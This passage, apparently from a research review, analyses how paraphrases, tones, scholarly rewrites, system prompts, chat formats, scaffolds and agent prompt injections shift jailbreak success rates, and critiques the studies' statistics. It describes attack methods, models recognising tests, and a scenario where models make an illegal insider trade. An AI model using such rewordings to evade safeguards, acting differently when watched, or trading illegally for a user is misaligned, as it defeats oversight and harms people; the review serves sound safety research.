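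These figures support the claim that two models with the same refusal rate can behave differently when the wording changes, but they do not measure it directly. The five neighbours can come from paraphrases of other prompts, so they may not ask for the same thing. The score also rises as the neighbours become less similar in wording and predictability, so a high score is hard to interpret as a contradiction. Anonto and colleagues do not report a simpler figure, the share of the 2,000 prompts that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. ParaGuard's results therefore cannot be used to confirm or correct the range of 6% to 18% from XSTest. They also identified refusals by set phrases such as apologies, which can misclassify an apologetic answer as a refusal.

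### Benchmark wordings are not neutral

Studies of rewording usually start from the canonical form of a request, which has a style of its own. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, pointed out that every request in AdvBench is a command, although models may react differently to the same request as a question. They wrote 440 requests as commands, ten in each of 44 categories of harm, and made 20 variants of each, which added 8,800 prompts. The variants included questions, slang, misspellings, persuasion techniques, encodings and other languages. Across more than 50 models, the variants produced clearly different rates.

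Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, reused these variants on 17 systems, including VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained for reasoning. It fulfilled 38.5% of the original requests, an average of 29.0% across the variants, and 58.8% with the most effective variant. The average is low partly because undecodable replies to encoded requests count as failed attacks. Here again, a tester could report either a fall or a large rise from the same data.

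In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied how much the canonical style matters. They collected 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks, including AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and had GPT-4o reduce each one to a short phrase naming the harmful aim. GPT-4o could use only words from the original, and it mostly removed wording about the form of the answer, such as an instruction to create a list. The researchers then sent both versions to 36 models, and in 32 of them the original had a higher success rate than the short phrase. Two other judge models gave similar results, and neither model size nor release date made a significant difference.

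Xiao and colleagues conclude that benchmarks report inflated success rates because the style of the requests adds successes that the harmful aim alone would not. This conclusion depends on treating the bare phrase as the true form of the request. But a bare phrase names a subject without saying what the user wants to know about it, and it is not the normal way to ask for something. In some cases GPT-4o also removed a demand for detailed instructions or a condition on how to carry out the task, so a less useful response may reflect a less specific request. The result does show that a canonical form is one style among others, and often a relatively effective one. This may help explain why most significant changes in Zhou and colleagues' study were decreases, since their canonical forms came from two of the same benchmarks.

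A smaller experiment avoids this problem by adding styles to the same text instead of removing them. Xiao and colleagues requested answers to 50 harmful aims in each of six styles, including a list, a news story and a legal document. Averaged over the 36 models, the increase in the rate ranged from 1.5 percentage points for a list to 28.7 for a literary style, the most effective of the six. The effect varied by model. The legal style raised the average by 5.1 points, but the rate rose in only 16 of the 36 models.

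### Changing the tone

A user can also change the tone of a request without changing what it asks for. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, such as polite, angry and flattering, and sent them to 16 models. They sampled 512 requests from three collections, including 200 from HarmBench. They made one set of prompts from templates, inserting each request into a fixed sentence for each tone. For the other set, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite each request individually. They told it to keep the meaning but do not report checking that it did.

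In their best-known result, the attack success rate on the HarmBench requests for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, rose from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with GPT-4.1's rewrites. Averaged over all 16 models, the rate rose from 10.4% to 36.1%. At first sight, this contradicts the small effects that Zhou and colleagues found.

Individual tones, however, had average rates across the models on HarmBench that ranged from 2.3% to 13.8%. The mean over all eleven tones was 7.4%, and only three tones exceeded the 10.4% rate for the original wording. On the other two collections, the mean over tones was also no higher than the original rate.

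An overall rate of 36.1% cannot be an average of rates that are all below 14%. Panda and Rai do not say how they counted, but the figures make sense if a request counted as a success when at least one of its eleven versions succeeded. At one point they describe the increase this way, saying it shows that "at least one linguistic style" gets past the safeguards. If they counted this way, they are comparing eleven attempts at the styled request with one at the original. The 57 points would then measure what an attacker gains by trying every tone, and would greatly overstate the effect of any single tone.

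Some of the increase may still come from tone rather than from the number of attempts. As a defence, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite the styled requests in a neutral tone before the target model saw them. On HarmBench this reduced the average success rate from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the original 10.4%. The paper does not make clear whether they also counted a success in any of eleven neutral versions here. If they did, extra attempts without a change of tone added almost nothing. If they used one neutral version per request, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of tone. A fair test would give the original request eleven attempts, or use eleven plain paraphrases of it, and compare any-success rates.

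### Turning the request into another task

The largest one-shot effects come from prompts that disguise the request as an exercise. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by MLCommons, in five literary or scholarly styles. Each rewritten request was then inserted into a template with a task, such as analysing or interpreting the text, whose answer would contain the harmful information.

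They tested 31 models, including several of the most advanced in spring 2026. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time. The five methods succeeded between 36.8% and 64.7% of the time, and about 55% overall. These rates are shares of responses, so unlike Panda and Rai's figures, they do not depend on giving an attacker several attempts at each request.

Attack success rates for individual models on the rewritten prompts ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's three models had a combined rate of 16.7%, 14 points above their rate on the original requests. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a rate of 74.1%, an increase of 72.5 points. By subtraction, the original requests succeeded about 3% of the time on Anthropic's models and 2% on Kimi, so a test using only those requests would have made the two look about equally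 safe.

The exact rates are uncertain because of how the responses were judged. Three language models voted on each response, and all three were also among the models under test. They saw the response without the request and were told to mark doubtful cases as unsafe. Galisai and colleagues also give no figure for how well their rewrites preserved the intent of the requests, although the rewriting changed the text far more than a paraphrase does. If a rewrite had drifted towards a milder subject, a detailed answer could still have looked harmful to judges who did not know the original request. Such errors could explain part of an increase of 50 points, but hardly all of it, since the same judges with the same instructions gave a rate of only 3.84% for the original requests.

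### When a rewording becomes another attack

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) grades rewordings on three levels by how much of the content they keep. The first level keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one, and the third may drop any number. Most of Zhou and colleagues' rewordings would belong to the first level, and the indirect questions that lost part of their meaning would belong to the second or third. The scale doesn't cover what a rewording adds, though, and the tones and scholarly exercises can keep all of a request's content while adding an emotional appeal or a second task.

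The definition of a template offers a more practical test. If the added text would work just as well with a different request, it belongs to the attack, and a change in the success rate measures that attack. Galisai and colleagues' task instructions and Panda and Rai's fixed sentences meet this test. A faithful translation does not, because it adds no text that a tester could reuse with another request. GPT-4.1's rewrites fall in between, since they add a tone but fit it to each request. Their average success rate on HarmBench was 36.1%, compared with 19.8% for the fixed sentences, so a tester who used only the fixed sentences would have underestimated the effect of a change in tone.

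The rows of the next table give, in order, the average across Zhou and colleagues' five models, Latif and colleagues' figures for VibeThinker-3B, Panda and Rai's figures for HarmBench, and Galisai and colleagues' figures for their 31 models.

| Change to the request | Original wording | Average rewording | At least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, translation, indirect question | 12.4% | 10.5% | 20.5% |
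| Twenty SORRY-Bench variants | 38.5% | 29.0% | not given |
| Eleven tones | 10.4% | 7.4% | 36.1% |
| Scholarly rewriting with a new task | 3.8% | 55.1% | not given |

In the first three rows, the average rewording was less successful than the original. The apparent conflict between Zhou and colleagues and Panda and Rai therefore comes mostly from the counting rule, because eleven versions give more chances of success than five. Only the scholarly rewriting raised the average, and it added a new task as well as new wording. On this evidence, the large one-shot increases come from a different kind of attack and are weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing alone.

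However, the amount of added text does not reliably predict the size of the effect. In Xiao and colleagues' smaller experiment, one short style instruction raised the average rate by 28.7 points, while another equally short one raised it by 1.5. The four rows also come from different models, requests and judges. None of these studies applied the whole range of changes, from a plain paraphrase to a new task, to the same models while checking the intent at every step.

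Checking that a reworded prompt keeps the original intent matters more as the changes grow, and skipping the check can bias the success rate in either direction. Zhou and colleagues' judge compared each response with the original request, so a rewording that lost the intent tended to lower the rate. A judge given only the response may count a full answer to a different question as a success, which raises the rate. Galisai and colleagues could measure this effect by having a judge compare each rewritten prompt with its original, then recalculating the success rate for only the prompts that keep the original intent.

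## Changing the fixed text around the request

A request reaches the target model along with text that stays the same across requests. The attacker writes some of this text, such as an instruction about the form of the answer. The developer supplies the system prompt and the markers that identify each speaker, and often adds software that passes the model's output through further steps. Testers can change any of these without changing the request, and doing so shifts the success rate by anywhere from less than one percentage point to 96 points.

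A developer normally runs a product with one system prompt and one chat format, so an attack success rate measured with a different prompt or format does not describe the product people use.

### Switching three pieces of text on and off

In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent the 520 requests in AdvBench to seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The prompts varied in whether they included a system prompt, an instruction template that dictates how the answer should begin, and an attack. For six of the models, the system prompt asked for cautious and harmless behaviour.

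The team used four attacks. The first encoded the request, the second added a string of characters found by automated search, and the third added an emotional appeal. The fourth tried 100 random variations of spelling and capitals and kept the most harmful response, so its rate is closer to an any-success rate than to a one-shot rate. A judge model, MD-Judge, scored responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and a score of 3 or more counted as a success. Three people labelled 52 responses as safe or unsafe, and their labels agreed closely with the judge's (kappa 0.885).

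The table shows success rates, in percent, for the encoded requests. SFT models learned from example answers, and DPO models also learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | With and without the system prompt | With and without the instruction template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22.11 / 31.15 | 23.07 / below 1 |
| Llama 3 | 1.53 / 6.53 | 1.53 / 0 |
| Zephyr-SFT | 96.15 / 92.88 | 96.15 / 0 |
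| Zephyr-DPO | 11.73 / 10.38 | 11.73 / below 1 |
| Mistral-CAI (SFT) | 84.80 / 84.03 | 85.19 / 0 |
| Mistral-Anthropic (DPO) | 8.26 / 16.53 | 8.26 / below 1 |

Removing the system prompt raised the rate for Llama 2 by nine points, but made little difference for Mistral-CAI and slightly lowered the rate for Zephyr-SFT. The increase for Llama 2 is probably not just noise. The same Llama 2 configuration, with all three parts present, appears in three tables with rates of 22.11%, 23.07% and 24.23%, which suggests that repeated runs differ by about two points.

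The most striking result, Zephyr-SFT's drop from 96.15% to 0, is poor evidence that small rewordings matter. The instruction template specifies how the answer should open and supplies a set phrase for declining, so removing it changes the task. Small models may also struggle to read an encoded request, and the judge gives a confused reply the same safety score as a refusal. The rate may have fallen to 0 because the model did not understand the request without the template, which would have nothing to do with its safety training.

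The emotional appeal is a better test because the request stays readable. Removing the instruction template from this attack lowered the rate for Zephyr-SFT from 85% to 49% but raised it for Zephyr-DPO, a further-trained version of the same model, from 9% to 23%, possibly because Zephyr-DPO had often used the template's option to decline. The gap between the two models was 76 points with the template and 26 without it, so the benefit of DPO training, as measured by this attack, depends heavily on one instruction.

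### Testing the tests

Machado and colleagues conclude that an ASR from a single prompt configuration can mislead, and that researchers should analyse ASRs statistically. They examined 40 papers on LLM safety evaluation from 2022 to 2025 and found four that used some kind of statistical method. Two of these reported precision and recall, which measure a classifier's accuracy, one tested for differences in privacy leakage, and one measured agreement between annotators. Machado and colleagues would exclude the last two, leaving 5%. Precision and recall do not test whether two success rates differ by more than chance, so on a strict reading the figure is zero. Machado and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 40 papers, so the audit suggests a common weakness but does not establish how common it is across the field.

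Their own statistics also have problems. For the main results they used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of scores in two independent groups. But the groups were not independent, because both configurations used the same 520 requests. Ignoring this pairing usually makes a test less sensitive, so the error is more likely to have hidden real differences than created false ones. The test also compares scores across the whole range from 1 to 5, so a significant result does not necessarily mean that the success rates differ.

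The number of tests probably does not explain most of the significant results. Of the 74 tests comparing configurations scored by MD-Judge, 64 have a p-value below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about four. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would leave 49 significant.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) uses a more suitable analysis for a similar design. It compares a baseline with six other prompt families on the same 300 requests and five models, using McNemar tests paired by request and a Bonferroni correction for 30 comparisons. Most of the significant changes were reductions in harmful compliance. Gemma 2 9B's rate, for example, fell from 12.00% to 0.33% in one family, though Mistral 7B's rose from 91.00% to 98.67% in the same family.

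Errors in Machado and colleagues' tables are more worrying than the choice of test. One table gives Vicuna's success rate as 8% with encoded requests and 0.57% with plain ones, which would mean encoding helped the attacker. Another table gives the plain rate as 57%, so the 0.57 is almost certainly a fraction in a column of percentages. The p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵ also fits only the larger difference, between 57% and 8%. With this correction, encoding the requests reduced Vicuna's rate from 57% to 8%.

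Two tables for different attacks also have five identical rows, including the p-values. These rows fit the other results for the emotional appeal but not those for the searched string, so someone probably copied them into the wrong table. For the attack with 100 random variations, Zephyr-DPO has a rate of 34% in one table and 85% in another, although both list the same configuration.

Machado and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a second judge, Llama Guard, this time using McNemar's test. For the effect of the system prompt on encoded requests, the two analyses agreed for only one of the six models, Llama 2, on whether the difference was significant, although the paper describes the results as similar. The rate for Zephyr-SFT with all three parts present was 96% with MD-Judge and 58% with Llama Guard. The study is good evidence that an instruction about the answer can greatly change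 an ASR, and that the direction depends on the model and the attack, but its individual rates are too uncertain to reuse.

### What a system prompt changes

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports larger effects of the system prompt in tests of adversarial prompts on Llama 2-chat 7B. The success rate was 92% with no system prompt, 82% with one that emphasised helpfulness, and 51% with the model's original prompt, which emphasised both helpfulness and safety. When Llama Guard was the judge, the rates were 95%, 93% and 74%. The drop from no system prompt to the original one was therefore 41 points according to the first judge and 21 according to Llama Guard. The original prompt also made the model refuse harmless questions, so it is no longer recommended.

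Newer models also respond to such prompts. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a system prompt lowered a Qwen3.5 model's average compliance across reworded SORRY-Bench requests from 25.4% to 19.0%, without further training. The reduction was largest for the most effective rewordings. Compliance with requests that used a logical appeal, for instance, fell from 59.3% to 46.2%, though these requests remained the most successful of the persuasive rewordings reported with both prompts.

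A lower ASR can mean that the model has become better at recognising harmful requests, or just that it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two quantities then describe the model:

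d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, c, measures bias against refusing, so a model with a lower c refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail and in three wordings each. They tested ten open models on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, and three leading commercial models on much smaller samples. The average c was 0.302 for prompts that prioritised refusal and 0.553 for those that prioritised answering, and it was lower for the refusal prompts in all 13 models. More detailed prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 for the vaguest to 0.363 for the most detailed, without significantly changing d′. The priority also affected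 d′, but less strongly and less consistently than it affected c.

For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, a drop in c from 0.553 to 0.302 lowers the share of unsafe requests it does not refuse from 26% to 19% and raises the share of safe requests it refuses from 4% to 7%. In a test with only harmful requests, this would look like an improvement in safety, and the extra refusals of safe requests would not be measured.

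These results mostly compare different instructions rather than different wordings of one instruction, because the analysis combines the three wordings of each prompt. They also measure refusals of plain requests. A response that asks for clarification counts as a non-refusal, although it gives an attacker nothing. Evidence about the newest models is limited, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests. The automated labels matched a human rater's on only 68.6% of 105 responses from these three models.

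### Markers that the user never sees

Chat models receive a conversation as one text, with special markers that show where it starts, who is speaking and where each turn ends. Users of a commercial chatbot normally cannot change these markers, but someone who runs a downloaded model can, and a tester can change them by accident.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured how much the chat format affects attack success on Llama 3.2 3B. They used 1,600 HarmBench prompts, five for each of 320 requests. With the standard chat format, 12.18% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 35.69% without it. The requests were the same in both cases, so a tester who forgot the chat format would report almost three times the correct rate for the model in normal use.

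The study mainly examined distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Budathoki and colleagues distilled the model on harmless data, in either a plain or a chat format, and tested the original and both distilled versions in several formats. The table shows the success rates in percent.

| Format during the test | Original model | Distilled in plain format | Distilled in chat format |
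|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | 12.18 | 29.81 | 39.75 |
| No start and end markers | 16.38 | 17.50 | 25.75 |
| No role labels | 22.31 | 22.50 | 24.75 |
| Plain instruction | 35.44 | 33.31 | 42.56 |

In the standard chat format, distillation in the plain format appears to have raised the attack success rate by 17.6 points. Without the start and end markers, the increase is 1.1 points, and with the plain instruction format the distilled model looks slightly safer than the original. Testing in another format would therefore have supported a different conclusion about the effect of training, even if every model had been given the same format. The standard format is the right choice for judging a model that people will use in that format.

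### The software around the model

Developers often embed a model in a scaffold, software that calls it several times, gives it tools or divides its work into parts. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared direct calls with three scaffolds on six models and four benchmarks, scoring 60,112 responses. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the model can then revise. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, answers each in a separate call and combines the results.

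The benchmarks test for social bias, endorsement of common misconceptions, agreement with the user's opinions (sycophancy), and correct decisions about when to refuse. Their scores are the share of safe or correct answers rather than an ASR. The table shows this share for direct calls and the percentage-point change with each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
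| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. Even a single model's results differed widely between benchmarks. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

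Part of the map-reduce effect comes from a change in the question. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the separate parts almost never received the answer options. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and five models, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. In a separate comparison on the three safety benchmarks, models scored 5 to 20 points higher on open-ended versions of questions than on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, though the two versions also needed different scoring methods. Mou and colleagues reported in SG-Bench, an early study from 2024, that safety training carries over poorly between types of task and prompt. According to Gringras, they found that most models did worse at judging content than at writing it.

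In another experiment, Gringras built three versions of a scaffold that made the same four calls but differed in how insistently they told the model to check for a problem. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than four points for every model. The most insistent version lowered it for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2), mainly because the models more often answered that a passage did not contain the answer when it did. On the misconception questions, insistent instructions to check for misconceptions raised accuracy by up to 18.7 points. Because the number of calls was constant, the instructions must have caused these differences, which are the study's clearest evidence that fixed text matters as well as the structure of the software.

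Only a small part of the study involved harmful requests. On 125 unsafe prompts, Llama 4's refusal rate fell from 94.4% with direct calls to 83.2% with map-reduce, although its overall score barely changed. None of the prompts used a jailbreak, so the results do not show how scaffolds affect an attack's success rate.

Gringras also used generalizability theory to estimate how reliably an overall safety score would separate these models on other benchmarks and scaffolds. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is so wide that the score could be useless or very good. The estimate was based on only five models, and leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised it to 0.58. The largest source of inconsistency was that models ranked differently on different benchmarks, so the low estimate is not evidence that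 scaffolds make safety scores unreliable. Gringras is right that the estimate does not support approving a model based on one overall score.

### Instructions hidden in an agent's data

Prompt injections against agents contain another kind of fixed text. An attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as emails, web pages or tool output, hoping that the agent will follow it instead of the user's instruction. The hidden instruction combines an aim, which corresponds to the request in a chat test, with wording that can be reused for other aims, like a template. In AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues compared several general wordings for the same injected aims and found large differences in success.

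The developer's text also affects these tests. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) covers 20 types of attack on agents connected to outside tools, and measures the effect of adding one safety prompt to 13 models. The prompt reduced the ASR by 21.5% for attacks that run malicious code and by 21.4% for those that steal credentials. For two subtler types, which influence the agent's choice between tools, it raised the ASR by 9.4% and 7.3%, and nine of the 13 models became more vulnerable to each. The evidence for the reductions is stronger (p < 0.01). The increases passed only the 0.05 threshold, which about one in 20 attack types would pass by chance. Still, a test with only the malicious-code and credential-theft attacks would have overstated the safety prompt's benefit.

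That experiment changed the defender's text, so it does not measure how sensitive current agents are to the attacker's wording. To measure that, a tester would have to vary only the phrasing and keep the user's task, the injected goal and its position in the data the same. The tester would also need to record whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that fails to read the poisoned email cannot follow the instruction inside it. Such an agent would look safe only because it failed at the task, just as a small model looks safe when it cannot decode an encoded request.

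## Why the same request in other words gets a different answer

A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another because its refusals depend on particular words, or because its training did not include anything like the second wording. It may also have learned the published wordings of benchmark requests. The new wording may also change how the model interprets the request, in which case the different answer may be unrelated to its safeguards.

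More than one of these explanations can be true, and they affect how to interpret a low ASR. A model that has only learned a benchmark's texts could be much less safe than its score suggests.

### Refusals that depend on certain words

Developers often train models to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals. These requests also contain harmless material. For example, a request for help with a fraudulent advertising video mentions making a video, and training may link refusal to that too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls this harmless material a refusal trigger.

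To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from requests in a training set. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless remainders in three steps, matching the three levels described earlier. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 without its usual safeguards and trained it to refuse the original harmful requests (20% of the training weight) and to answer ordinary requests helpfully (80%). Before this training, the model refused at most 3.6% of the harmless texts at any step. Afterwards, it refused 71.4% of the remainders, 70.6% of the first-step rewordings, 64.3% of the second-step rewordings and 45.4% of the third-step rewordings.

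Training on harmful requests taught the model to refuse harmless ones that resembled them. But the first step, an ordinary paraphrase, lowered the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. Most of the drop came in the last step, where the rewordings could leave out several objects or actions. The refusals seem to have depended more on the subject matter than on the exact words.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) ran the opposite test by removing the alarming language from harmful requests. They argue that benchmark requests are full of openly sinister phrases that real attackers would avoid. The requests are also repetitive. Removing near-duplicates from AdvBench left only 207 of its 520 requests.

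After GPT-5.1 rewrote the AdvBench requests, the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. On HarmBench it rose from 10.6% to 79.1%. These rates count one attempt per request, so extra attempts do not explain the increase. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored 0% on the original AdvBench requests. On the rewritten ones, Flash had the highest rate of the ten models (95.7%) and GPT-4o had the second lowest (81.2%).

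Golchin and Wetter conclude that sinister language causes most refusals. But their experiment does not isolate language, because the rewriting also moved requests out of their real-world setting. That makes it partly a different attack, like Galisai and colleagues' scholarly exercises, and the main results combine the effects of both changes. GPT-5.1 was also the judge, though it compared each response with the original aim and had instructions to give safer ratings when a rewrite had lost that aim. The increase is too large to be mostly judge error, but it is unknown how much of it comes from vocabulary.

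Zhou and colleagues translated requests into Chinese, which replaced every word, yet this significantly raised the rate of harmful responses on only one of their five models. If refusals depend on cues, the cues must be closer to concepts, such as theft, than to strings of English letters.

### Wordings that training missed

Safety training may instead work well on prompts similar to its examples and less well on others. Some wordings not designed as attacks would then get through. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, looked for such wordings. They had GPT-4o write 1,000 paraphrases of each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, without telling it to get past safeguards. The table shows the results in percent.

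| Model | Published wording, one try | Published wording, any of 100 tries | Average paraphrase | Any of 1,000 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 2.2 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29 | 40 | 26.4 | 92 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11 | 50 | 18.2 | 88 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 70 | 35.7 | 91 |

The high rates in the last column are any-success rates. On GPT-4o, 67% of requests succeeded at least once, but only 2.2% of the paraphrases did. When Addepalli and colleagues also generated questions from details that a harmful answer would contain, the two figures rose to 89% and 3.6%. The online summary of Addepalli's talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts* mixes up the two rates. It says GPT-4 complied with "over 90% of reworded harmful requests", but the correct figure for GPT-4o is under 4%.

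Still, the successes did not come only from the number of attempts. For 38% of the requests, at least ten of the 1,000 paraphrases worked on GPT-4o. If a tester picked 100 paraphrases of such a request at random, the chance that at least one of them worked would be

1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991) ≈ 65%

or higher. So 100 paraphrases would be expected to succeed on at least 25% of all the requests (0.38 × 0.65), compared with 3% for 100 repeats of the published wording. The repeats even had the advantage of a higher temperature, 0.5 instead of 0.

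Some of these successes may be answers to milder questions. As far as the procedure is described, the judge saw the paraphrase and the response but not the original request. In an example from Addepalli's talk, a request for instructions becomes a question about the steps commonly involved, which a person could ask for other reasons.

Addepalli and colleagues also found that the any-success rate fell when they counted only rewordings very similar to the original. This would be expected if safety training works best on prompts similar to its examples, but a stricter similarity limit also leaves fewer rewordings to try, which alone would lower the rate. A proper test would compare equal numbers of rewordings at each distance from the training examples, which developers rarely publish.

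### Learned benchmark wordings

The three newer models in the table gave no harmful answers to the published wordings, and Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the models' training may have included these requests. The paraphrase results offer some support for this explanation, because the published wording succeeded less often than the average paraphrase on the newer models but about as often on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

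The differences are small, though. Even if the published wordings were no different from any other paraphrase, GPT-4o would have refused or safely answered all 100 about one time in ten. All three newer models are less likely to have scored zero by luck, but their results are not independent, because models tend to refuse many of the same requests.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that models have not generally learned to refuse the published texts. The canonical wordings, taken from AdvBench and HarmBench, had been public for longer, but they drew harmful content slightly more often on average than the rewordings did. If models had learned to refuse the published texts, the canonical wordings should have drawn harmful content least often.

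In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Aithos compared a prompt published in a 2023 paper with 200 new equivalents of different lengths, running each variant 100 times per model. The prompt describes an AI assistant that has the chance to trade on inside information. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in over 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and rarely with much shorter or much longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade.

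Aithos suggests that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 failed on the prompt because they had seen it in training. But Qwen 3 failed about as often on variants of similar length, so the exact text was not essential. Several older models also did worst near the published prompt, including some whose training data ended before its publication. Selection could explain both results. The original researchers published a prompt that had led GPT-4 to misbehave, and a prompt chosen for that reason may work unusually well on other models too. Testing a single scenario is not enough to distinguish the effect of selection from that of training.

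### Changes in meaning

Rewording can also make a request harder to understand or make it seem more or less harmful. Refusals can change even when the request is harmless. Models answered some of Zhou and colleagues' harmless prompts in one form and refused them in another.

Encoded requests are an extreme case, because a model that cannot decode them looks safe. To distinguish a failure to decode from good safeguards, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compares refusals of harmless requests in encoded and plain text. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the encoded harmful requests, which fits either explanation. If it also refuses 99% of the encoded harmless requests but only 10% of the plain ones, the encoding caused most of those refusals, and the result for harmful requests is poor evidence of good safeguards. If it refuses 95% of the plain ones too, the encoding made little difference.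 The judge can also confuse the results by counting a reply that merely repeats the encoded text as a refusal.

Ordinary paraphrases are much easier to understand, so this explanation probably matters less for them. The more likely problem is that a paraphrase changes how harmful the request seems. A model that refuses to help commit fraud but then answers a general question about it may be making a reasonable distinction. The answer is a safety failure only if it would help with the original aim.

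### Why one explanation may not fit every template

Different attacks may work for different reasons. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 requests on five small open models. Across the models, the methods' median success rate ranged from 2% to 26%, and the highest success rate ranged from 14% to over 90%.

Kirch and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attack would succeed. For new prompts from attack methods in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. When they left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, accuracy was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing. Ministral 8B, which had little safety training,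 was an exception.

Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt. The probes may also have had too few successful attacks to learn from on some models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, where even the best method worked only 14% of the time. But if the inference is right, an explanation that fits one template may fail for another, and a model that resists one template may still be vulnerable to another.

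### Recognising a test

A model might also refuse because it recognises the prompt as a test. Stock jailbreak templates have circulated for years, so models seem likely to recognise them as tests. None of the studies described here tested this, and there seems to be no direct evidence either way. The existing research concerns benchmark prompts in general.

Models can recognize some tests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that open reasoning models described safety-benchmark prompts as tests in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found much less of this on an honesty benchmark, with even weak signs appearing in at most 6.1% of any model's responses. But the internal activations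 of all six models they studied distinguished the benchmark's prompts from real users' messages better than chance.

Models that appear to distinguish tests from real use may only be responding to the format of the prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing. The best model scored 0.714. When the researchers used both test-like and casual formats for each purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed good at the task were close to guessing because they had mostly been recognising the benchmark format.

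It is also unclear how much recognizing a test affects whether models refuse. Nayan and colleagues sent 200 HarmBench requests to 35 models, with and without added statements about the situation. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If models refused because they believed they were being tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both made the request seem more serious.

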